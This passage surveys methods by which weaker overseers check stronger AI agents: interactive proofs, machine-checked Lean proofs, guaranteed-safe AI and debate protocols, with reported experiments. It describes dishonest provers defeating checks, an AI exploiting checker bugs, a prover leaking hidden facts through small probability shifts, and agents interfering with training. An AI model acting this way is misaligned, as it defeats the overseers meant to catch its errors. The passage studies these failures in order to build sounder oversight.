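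The overseer has to estimate the 10% figure from how the agents were developed, because ten favourable reports look the same whether or not the agents share a flaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists shared weights, training data, training processes and research methods common to many papers as causes of correlated errors. Human reviewers add to the problem when they share the same biases.

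Comparing reports in pairs may not reveal that their errors are dependent. For example, suppose two reports are each wrong half the time, independently, and a third is wrong whenever exactly one of the first two is. The errors of any two reports are then independent, even though knowing whether two of them are wrong is enough to work out whether the third is. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, the arguments in all the papers that assumed it could not fail together.

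The overseer could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer correlations to model. The overseer would then have to defer to that agent's judgement about which papers to leave out.

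## Proofs that a weaker checker can verify

An overseer who can check a proof of the agent's claim does not have to trust the agent. A sound checker rarely accepts a false claim, no matter what the agent does or how much computing power it has. This is the strongest guarantee available to a weaker party, but it covers only claims that someone has stated precisely.

The simplest proof that a weaker checker can verify is a written certificate, such as a completed Sudoku grid. A false claim has no valid certificate, so even an agent with unlimited computing power cannot supply one. Many safety claims are coNP statements and probably lack short certificates, but an overseer can still verify them if it can ask the agent randomly chosen questions.

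### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. An efficient verifier (here the overseer) exchanges messages with a prover (here the agent) and then accepts or rejects the claim. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the requirements for a function F* that gives the correct output for each input:

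- Completeness: there is an honest prover that always gets the verifier to accept the correct output F*(x), for every input x.
- Soundness: for every prover, every input x and every wrong output y, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s, the soundness error.

If s is 1/2, the overseer can repeat the exchange 40 times with new random choices and accept only if every run succeeds. The chance of accepting a wrong output then falls below one in a trillion.

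In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means that the claims with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. One example is whether an agent with a fixed-size context and tools that always stop will ever request a dangerous program. An overseer who could not answer that question alone could verify the answer in polynomial time by interacting with a strong enough prover. The theorem does not extend to the general halting problem.

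### The sum-check protocol on a small case

Shamir's proof relies on the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs of 0s and 1s. For example, with arithmetic modulo 101, the polynomial g(x, y) = 2xy + x at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has the values 0, 0, 1 and 3, which sum to 4. An overseer could easily add these four values, but a polynomial in 100 variables would require adding 2¹⁰⁰ values.

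An honest agent that claims the sum is 4 proves it as follows:

1. The agent leaves x as a variable, adds up over y and sends g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 3x = 4x.
2. The overseer checks that 4x gives a total of 4 over x = 0 and x = 1. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and substitutes it for x. The claim is now that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 40.
3. The agent sends g(10, y) = 20y + 10.
4. The overseer checks that 10 + 30 = 40 and picks a second random number, say 7. It computes g(10, 7) = 150, which is 49 modulo 101, and accepts because 20 × 7 + 10 gives the same value.

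Suppose the agent claims that the sum is 5. It cannot send 4x, which would fail the first check, so it must send a different polynomial of degree at most 1, perhaps 5x, which passes because 0 + 5 = 5. But two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree on at most one number modulo 101, and 5x agrees with 4x only at 0. If the overseer picks 0, the remaining claim is true and the agent can finish honestly. If it picks 10, the agent has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 50, when the true value is 40.

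The agent must then lie again, perhaps by sending 30y + 10. This agrees with the true polynomial, 20y + 10, only at 0. If the overseer picks 7, the agent's polynomial gives 220, which is 18 modulo 101. The overseer computes g(10, 7) = 49 and rejects.

Each random pick lets the agent escape detection with probability at most 1/101, so the overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. For n variables, degree at most d in each variable and a prime modulus p, the same argument gives an error probability of at most nd/p. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a modulus of 2⁶¹ − 1, this is about 10⁻¹⁶.

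More computing power does not help the agent, because the bound comes from counting the points where two polynomials agree. But the bound requires the overseer's choices to be unpredictable. An agent that knew the first pick would be 10 could have sent 89x + 59. This polynomial passes the check for a sum of 5 and has the true value, 40, at x = 10, so the agent could have told the truth from then on.

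The protocol applies to safety claims if the overseer can write the condition for a bad input as a polynomial. In this translation, "a and b" becomes ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. If a program misbehaves exactly when x is 1 and y is 0, the polynomial is x(1 − y), which equals 1 on the bad input and 0 on the other three. The sum over all inputs then counts the bad ones, and the agent must prove that the count is 0. The modulus must be larger than the highest possible count, or a positive count could wrap round to 0. For a long program, extra variables for the intermediate steps keep the degree low.

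### Proofs that an honest agent can afford

The honest prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time, in which case no real agent could do what the proof requires of it. In a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover does about as much work as the computation itself takes, and the verifier does far less. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum constructed such proofs in *Delegating Computation* for computations that a circuit with few layers can carry out.

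The overseer starts with the agent's claim about the output and works backwards. Each value in a layer depends on values in the layer below, and the overseer can write this dependence as a sum. A sum-check therefore reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the layer below. A circuit with a billion gates in 50 layers takes 50 reductions. The last claim is about the input, which the overseer has, so it can check that claim directly.

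The prover's overhead can be small because each random pick fixes one variable. Suppose the prover has to sum a table of 2ⁿ values, and the polynomial has degree 1 in each variable. Each pick then halves the table, so the total work is proportional to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + …, which is less than twice the work of going through the table once.

These proofs show that an agent carried out a specified computation correctly. For example, it could prove that a neural network with certain weights produced a certain answer, but the answer could still be wrong. The overseer also needs a description of the computation, which it may lack.

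### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues apply interactive proofs to trained models. In their example, a student gets an answer from a language model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. The score is an average, so the student cannot tell from it whether this answer is right. A self-proving model gives its answer, then responds to questions from a fixed verifier. It is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. If the verifier's soundness error is s, the model's answers on that distribution are correct with probability at least β − s.

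Soundness still holds for every input, however the model behaves, and only the success rate is an average. The overseer can discard rejected answers, though some will be correct answers that the model failed to prove.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. To prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, a model can supply the multipliers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide that difference, so none can be larger than 53.

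The model can be trained in two ways. In transcript learning, it imitates records of successful exchanges between the verifier and an honest prover. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own exchanges, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This method needs no honest prover, but the model must already succeed some of the time.

A small language model without this training found nearly every divisor but could not prove its answers. After transcript learning, it proved 60.3% of them, and reinforcement learning raised this to 78.3%. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the transcripts brought the rate to 96%. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) shows that the number of transcripts needed for a failure rate of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε², assuming a concave training objective, which neural networks do not generally have. The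 reinforcement method has nonetheless spread widely, in a form called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Someone has to build a verifier for each task and prove that it is sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores trained verifiers, which could cover tasks for which nobody can write one by hand. However, training a verifier does not prove that it is sound. Paradise notes that in a simple game between a trained prover and a trained verifier, an equilibrium guarantees soundness and completeness only if the verifier commits to its strategy first. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, which human verifiers can fail to do.

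### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Overseers have relied on proofs by stronger agents most in mathematics. Many AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a comparatively small program, the kernel, checks every step. The kernel can check a proof without any information about how it was found.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Dozens of AI agents had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a five-year project to formalise a different proof. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, that he compiled the code himself and that it passed Lean's check. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable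 5.2*, describe a repeat in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours. They started with 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first version.

Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he learned almost nothing new about the mathematics from the check. The Unique Games Conjecture, by contrast, was unproved until October, when OpenAI released an AI proof with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that no human appeared to have understood the proof at the time. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the paper could not be read without help from AI. Confidence in the result therefore rested almost entirely on the certificate at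 that point.

In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, whereas several without one had failed. He also expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. An overseer can therefore know that a theorem is true long before anyone can explain why.

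### What the overseer still has to read

A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms, if the checker works. The formal statement may still differ from what people meant, which lecture notes from MIT (2026) call "specification risk".

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound checker would reject any proof of this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof can pass the checker. For example, a theorem that "every reachable state of this controller is safe" would be trivially true if an error in the definition of "reachable" left no reachable states.

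Checking the statement can take little work. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a tool called comparator to confirm that the agents had proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose definitions human experts have checked. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, comparator also confirms that a proof uses only permitted axioms. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

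In other cases, the overseer has a lot to read. The company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning works for a famous theorem that experts already believe, but it gives little assurance about a new safety claim, which may be provable only because of a mistake in a definition.

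The Lean code may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 in which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

A correct formal theorem does not show that the written explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can repair or replace a faulty step. An overseer who reads the agent's summary instead of the formal proof to learn why a plan is safe relies on text that the checker never examined.

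### When the checker has a bug

Even if a checking procedure is sound against every prover, the program that implements it can still have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. An unrelated bug let it pass a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, as well. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

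In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the effort. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, one of which nanoda's developers had already fixed, so an up-to-date version would have rejected it. His reply is a good argument for using several checkers, though the case also shows that they can fail together. An agent that searches for proofs may find both bugs if exploiting them is easier than proving the theorem.

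By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI models had written one of them, con-leche, and proved that it is consistent if a certain set theory is. The official Lean kernel checked that proof. As with HOL4, the consistency proof rests on an assumption stronger than the system itself, which the overseer must accept without proof. A second new kernel, written in another programming language, protects against compiler bugs. Aaronson thinks that, until people fix the remaining problems, a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them to prove a false statement, but he saw no sign that any AI had done so.

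### Specifying harm and modelling the world

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and concerns numbers, which mathematicians have defined exactly. Some safety claims are also short and use exactly defined terms, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", but most are not like this. To prove that an agent will not harm anyone, someone must first define harm formally and describe how the agent's actions affect the world.

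For an agent that controls a hospital drug dispenser, "No patient receives more than the maximum dose" is easy to formalise, but an agent that withheld every dose would satisfy it. Adding a minimum dose would prevent this, but could require the agent to give a drug to a patient who had become allergic to it. A proof that the agent meets the specification would also need assumptions about how the drugs work, whether the sensors are accurate and what the nurses will do. A capable agent searching for plans that meet the specification may find harmful ones that its writers forgot to exclude.

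David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose to supply the missing parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes, usually with probabilities, how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or a proved bound on the probability that it does not.

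The overseer needs to trust only these three components, so the system that proposes actions can be as complicated as its developers like. AI systems could also help people write the model and the specification, but people would still have to judge whether a very large formal description matches the world, because that cannot be proved.

How much a safety proof guarantees depends on how accurate its world model is. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm in the model to one in a million, and the model's probability for any event is within δ of the real one. The real probability of harm is then at most 10⁻⁶ + δ. If δ is 0.01, that probability could be as high as about one in a hundred. Showing from observations alone that δ is below one in a million would take millions of observations, about as many as it would take to establish a similar limit on harm by counting failures directly.

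The model can be inaccurate as long as it never understates the chance of harm. Engineers use the same idea when they design a bridge for heavier loads than they expect. They know which direction is cautious for a bridge, but with an agent that negotiates contracts or designs molecules, an assumption that is cautious about one kind of harm may understate another.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are unattainable in the near term. The most serious threats involve systems such as the human body, for which no sufficiently exact model exists. Even with such a model, the overseer would need detailed data about the starting conditions. Dickson also objects that a claim about a physical device, unlike a theorem about numbers, can't be verified from its proof alone. The overseer would also have to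 inspect the device to learn whether it matches the description in the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and suggest monitoring the system in use. If observations are inconsistent with the model, a simpler backup controller can take over. This protects only against errors that show up before they do serious damage, and only if the backup is safe in situations the model did not cover. For claims that nobody can formalise well enough to prove, an overseer must turn to a contest between agents or to arguments weaker than proof.

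## Debate between two strong agents before a weak judge

An overseer who cannot check a claim directly may still be able to settle a dispute about it. In a debate, one agent (the prover) defends a claim, another (the critic) attacks it, and the overseer judges. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by rewarding whichever side wins. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

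Suppose the prover claims that a program ends in a certain way after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the program's memory is small enough for the judge to read. The prover first states what the memory contains halfway through. If the claim about the end is false, the first or the second half must contain an error, whatever the prover states. The critic picks the half it disputes, the prover states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A truthful prover states the real contents each time and wins, because neither half ever contains an error.

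Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide every question in PSPACE by judging a debate, if both sides play optimally. A single prover can also prove every such claim, but the sum-check protocol it uses requires the overseer to write the computation as a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* explains that the result for debate still holds when some steps of the computation are human judgements, which nobody knows how to write as polynomials. One example is assessing a long legal contract, where a person would have to judge every passage.

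It is unrealistic to require optimal play, because the prover would generally have to run 2⁹⁹ steps of the program to state the first midpoint, and the critic would need a similar amount of computation to know which half is wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* also objects that debate assumes that the two agents have equal ability and a real incentive to oppose each other, and that one of them tells the truth.

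### Limiting the honest side's work

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, which requires much less computation from an honest agent. It covers polynomial-time computations, some of whose steps may call on human judgement. The prover runs the computation and records every step, including the answers it expects a person to give. The critic accepts this record or points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest prover runs the computation once, and an honest critic goes through it once. An opponent gains nothing from having exponentially more computing power, because an honest critic will find a wrong step in any incorrect record, and a dishonest critic has no wrong step to point to when the record is correct.

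In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge has to read. For a circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or 33 bits for a billion gates. The first log₂ s bits identify the disputed gate, and the other three give its claimed output and two inputs. The agents can also debate the judge's own computation this way, so for any question of length n that a debate of polynomial length can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n.

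People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the protocol, set out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), treats each human answer as random. At each step the prover states the probability that the next bit is 1, and both agents contribute to the random number that decides the bit. If the critic disputes a probability, the judge collects many human answers and compares their average with the stated probability. The computation must be K-Lipschitz, meaning that shifting the probability of every answer by up to ε shifts the probability of the final output by at most Kε. The number of answers the judge needs does not grow with the length of the computation, but for K = 1 the formula gives about 20 million, so a practical version would need far smaller constants.

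Even when the verdict is correct, the prover can also shift a probability by less than the judge's tolerance and let a hidden fact determine the direction of the shift. Holland and colleagues find that the information this reveals grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the prover moves a 50% estimate up or down by 0.001, someone who sees only the resulting bit learns roughly three millionths of a bit of information about the hidden fact, so conveying one yes-or-no fact would take several hundred thousand rounds. They partly address this by having the critic check for small errors that persist over many rounds, which requires extra work from the judge.

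### A flaw that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate still requires the prover to write out an entire argument that a person could judge step by step, which would be too long for many questions. Recursive debate avoids this by having the prover split a claim into parts and the critic choose one part to split further, so the agents expand only the branch they disagree about.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described an obstacle to this method, the obfuscated argument, which Barnes had encountered in experiments with human debaters. In such an argument, the prover splits a false claim into parts, at least one of which is false, but neither the honest critic nor the judge can tell which.

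Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes, and the prover claims that N is prime. The prover divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. One of these ten claims is false. The critic can run a fast test that shows N is not prime but does not reveal a factor, so the critic can only guess which range contains one, with a one in ten chance of being right. The prover then divides that range into ten, and the critic must guess again. If √N has 300 digits, the critic's chance of guessing right every time is about 10⁻³⁰⁰.

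An honest prover with a real prime could present the same argument. If the judge accepts arguments in which the critic finds no flaw, it will accept the false claim, but if it rejects them, it will also reject the true one. In this example the critic could show the judge the fast test instead, but in other cases an agent may have good reason to think a claim is wrong without an argument the judge could check.

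### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a protocol in which the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. An estimator replaces the critic and only has to give reasonable probabilities for where the flaw might be:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true. The prover earns a small first payoff in proportion to the probability the estimator gave to its answer.
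2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each part, which may depend on whether the earlier parts are true.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. If the prover said "too low", it earns the new probability minus the old one, multiplied by the weight of the round. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
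5. The prover chooses one part as the next current claim, and the agents return to step 2.
6. When a part is simple enough, a human judges it. The verdict, 1 for true or 0 for false, takes the place of the new probability in step 4.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each round counts for much more than the one before, so if the prover catches the estimator in a late round, it gains more than it lost in all the earlier ones.

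Suppose a software update is safe to install if at least two of three audit reports are right. Each report is right if at least two of its three test results are genuine, and a person can check a single result. All nine results are genuine, so the update is safe, but the estimator gives this a probability of only 20%. The prover says 20% is too low.

If the estimator now treats the reports as independent and gives each a 95% chance of being right, the implied probability of the main claim is 99.3%, and the prover earns 0.993 − 0.2 = 0.793 times the weight of the round. To avoid this loss, the estimator must give each report about 28.7%, which makes the chance that at least two of the three are right 20%. The prover then picks a report and says that 28.7% is too low. To stay consistent, the estimator must give each of that report's test results about 35.4%. When a person then checks one result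 and finds it genuine, the prover earns 1 − 0.354 = 0.646 times the highest weight, so the estimator can delay its loss but cannot make it small.

The estimator could be badly wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each part if the claim needed every part to be true. If the claim depends on 100 reports all being right, an estimate of 20% for the claim is consistent with 98.4% for each report. If each report also depends on 100 results all being genuine, the estimator can give each result 99.98%. The honest prover then earns only about 0.00016 in the last round.

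The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. For ρ below 1, a decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every part by less than ε from its correct value of 0 or 1 changes the probability of the claim by less than ρε. With three true parts and ε = 0.1, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.9 lowers the chance that at least two are true by 0.028. This is below 0.05, so an argument that needs any two of the parts is stable for ρ = 1/2. The chance that all three are true falls by 0.271, so an argument that needs all three is not stable.

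Suppose a dishonest prover defends a claim that is false because exactly one of its 100 necessary parts is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator can say that the claim is false and give each part a 99% probability of being true. These estimates are consistent with each other because the flaw is equally likely to be in any part. If the prover challenges the first estimate as too low, it gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in 1% of cases, for an average of zero. Challenging it as too high also averages zero. The prover can't expect to gain from any of these challenges because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

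### What the theorems guarantee

The formal result concerns questions of n bits whose answers a person could verify by checking an argument of about nᶜ steps, for some fixed c. It has two parts:

- Completeness: suppose that, for almost all questions, the argument has an (ε, 1/2)-stable decomposition and the prover can correctly answer every part of it. An honest prover then has a strategy that earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average for almost every question, however powerful the estimator is.
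- Soundness: for every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to a/n + η, where a is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows with 1/η².

If η is small compared with ε/n, a prover that is wrong a tenth of the time receives a payoff of at most about 0.9/n, while an honest one receives close to 1/n. Training on this payoff therefore favours honesty. In an equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε. This bound assumes that the decomposition is stable for all but a fraction ε/(4n) of questions, and that the prover can answer every part correctly for all but a fraction of the same size.

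Prover-estimator debate can be much more efficient than having a critic pick parts of an argument at random. For a 1,000-bit question with an argument of a billion steps, a random critic might find a single flaw once in a billion debates. In prover-estimator debate, the difference in payoff between right and wrong answers is about one in a thousand.

Only completeness requires stability. If a true answer has no stable argument, an honest prover may receive too low a payoff for training to reinforce its honesty. The overseer then sees a low average payoff and has no reason to rely on the answers. It loses a useful agent but is not misled, because soundness still holds for unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

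Soundness, however, requires the estimator to play well. The proof constructs such an estimator by correcting its probabilities step by step, as for outcome indistinguishability. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody can efficiently compute, so the overseer cannot build the estimator this way and has to hope that training finds one as good. If training doesn't, a prover could earn a high payoff with wrong answers. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of parts in each split. For ε = 0.1 and c = 2, the theorem's value of q is in the thousands, so this factor has thousands of digits.

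### Whether the obstacle is gone

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praises the technical work but does not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. In her view, the difficulty was always completeness, because an overseer could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to accept honest arguments without accepting dishonest ones of the same form, and Barnes says the new protocol does not solve the original examples. The stability condition rules out any proof that needs all its steps to be right. Even with 99.9% confidence in each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

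Barnes sees two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most of what an agent knows has a short, stable justification. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when the debaters could easily tell which branch contains a flaw, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma. It could then accept some long, unstable arguments. Neither would cover knowledge for which the agent has no argument people can understand.

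Irving agreed with Barnes and called for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to expose obfuscation. The post says that the protocol does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who also joined the discussion, thought the result should still significantly change the views of many people who knew about the problem. He asked whether Barnes's real concern was that showing a small estimator exists is too weak a result to matter in practice.

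Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would if the estimator could also see the prover's context or reasoning. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator therefore still faces the problem of informed oversight, although the human judge does not. The protocol also doesn't correct systematic human bias, which Irving acknowledged could make the answer unsafe even if someone checked every branch of the argument.

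*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. The prover splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise it picks a part at random, using probabilities it can compute from the structure of the argument without knowing which parts are false.

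In an example based on theirs, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 must be false. Picking one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false one. If each paper depends on 99 others in the same way, and so on for three levels, one debate has at least a 1.7% chance of catching the lie. About 270 debates raise this to 99%, whereas checking the whole tree would take 970,299 human judgements. If the prover had said that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, a single false one could reverse the conclusion. Catching a lie with the same confidence could take more than 500,000 debates, so the critic would object that the argument is too sensitive.

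Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. Each part gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity s is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, when the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and 99 for an argument that needs 99 parts to be true. Over d levels, the critic catches a lie with probability at least 1/sᵈ. This bound holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate only guarantees correctness on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for both sides, whatever the opponent does.

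They also prove that any protocol that can only query human judgement as a black box needs a number of human judgements proportional to sᵈ. This supports Barnes's view, since a long proof in which every step matters has high sensitivity, so no protocol of this kind can check it with few human judgements. They suggest that a critic able to solve the same problems as the prover might use that ability to avoid this limit, but they have no protocol that does so.

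The overseer may not need a second agent for arguments that tolerate errors. *How to Avoid Debate* gives a single-prover protocol for computations whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The overseer needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, provided the prover has limited computing power and cannot break certain cryptography.

### Evidence that fails together

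One way to make an argument stable is to support every human judgement in it with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If each piece is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that most of 101 independent pieces are wrong is below 10⁻³⁸. Small errors in individual pieces then have almost no effect on the conclusion.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines what happens when the pieces of evidence are not independent. As with the safety reports from similar agents, adding evidence does not help against a shared flaw. If the flaw makes every piece wrong in the same 5% of cases, the majority is wrong in those cases too, and checking the pieces one at a time reveals nothing unusual.

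Weaker correlations also limit what a majority vote can achieve. If every two pieces have a correlation of c between their errors, the average of k pieces varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent pieces. This can never exceed 1/c. With a correlation of 0.01, a billion pieces are worth no more than 100 independent ones by this measure. A standard inequality also limits how often the majority can be wrong when the number of pieces is very large. For an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.01, the limit is about 0.23%. The worst case is a rare shared flaw that makes just over half of the pieces fail at once.

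The correlations between AI judges can be much higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested single-model juries and found error correlations between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 family on one benchmark. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of such jurors is worth less than 1.1 independent ones. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

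Brown-Cohen and Irving had named the independence of evidence as an open problem, because querying the human judge cannot establish it. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates and refusing to trust a majority vote when the resulting upper bound on its error is too high. A prover could evade this check by offering independent evidence until an important question came up, then switching to correlated evidence.

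The separation between usefulness and safety also depends on independence here. The majority vote replaces the original computation with a new one, and the two are certain to agree closely only if the evidence is independent enough. Otherwise, the debate may correctly establish what most of the evidence supports but still give the wrong answer to the original question.

### Experiments with people and language models

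Barnes argues that experiments should test whether judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. In recent experiments, judges often beat the baseline by a significant margin but are still far from very high reliability.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Groups of judges with weighted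 votes did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Since guessing would be right half the time, even these groups would be unreliable overseers.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse.

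A critic seems to help only if it knows more than the judge and the judge checks what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports tests of five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's accuracy, averaged equally over right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with letting the proposer argue alone. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference. The critic in those pairs was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to rely on. Further rounds of rebuttal did not improve the results in any pair. With only five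 pairs tested, this explanation of when a critic helps is tentative.

The gap in skill between the overseer and the agent matters more as agents improve. Elasky and colleagues recount a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. For a given gap, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four games as the agents became stronger.

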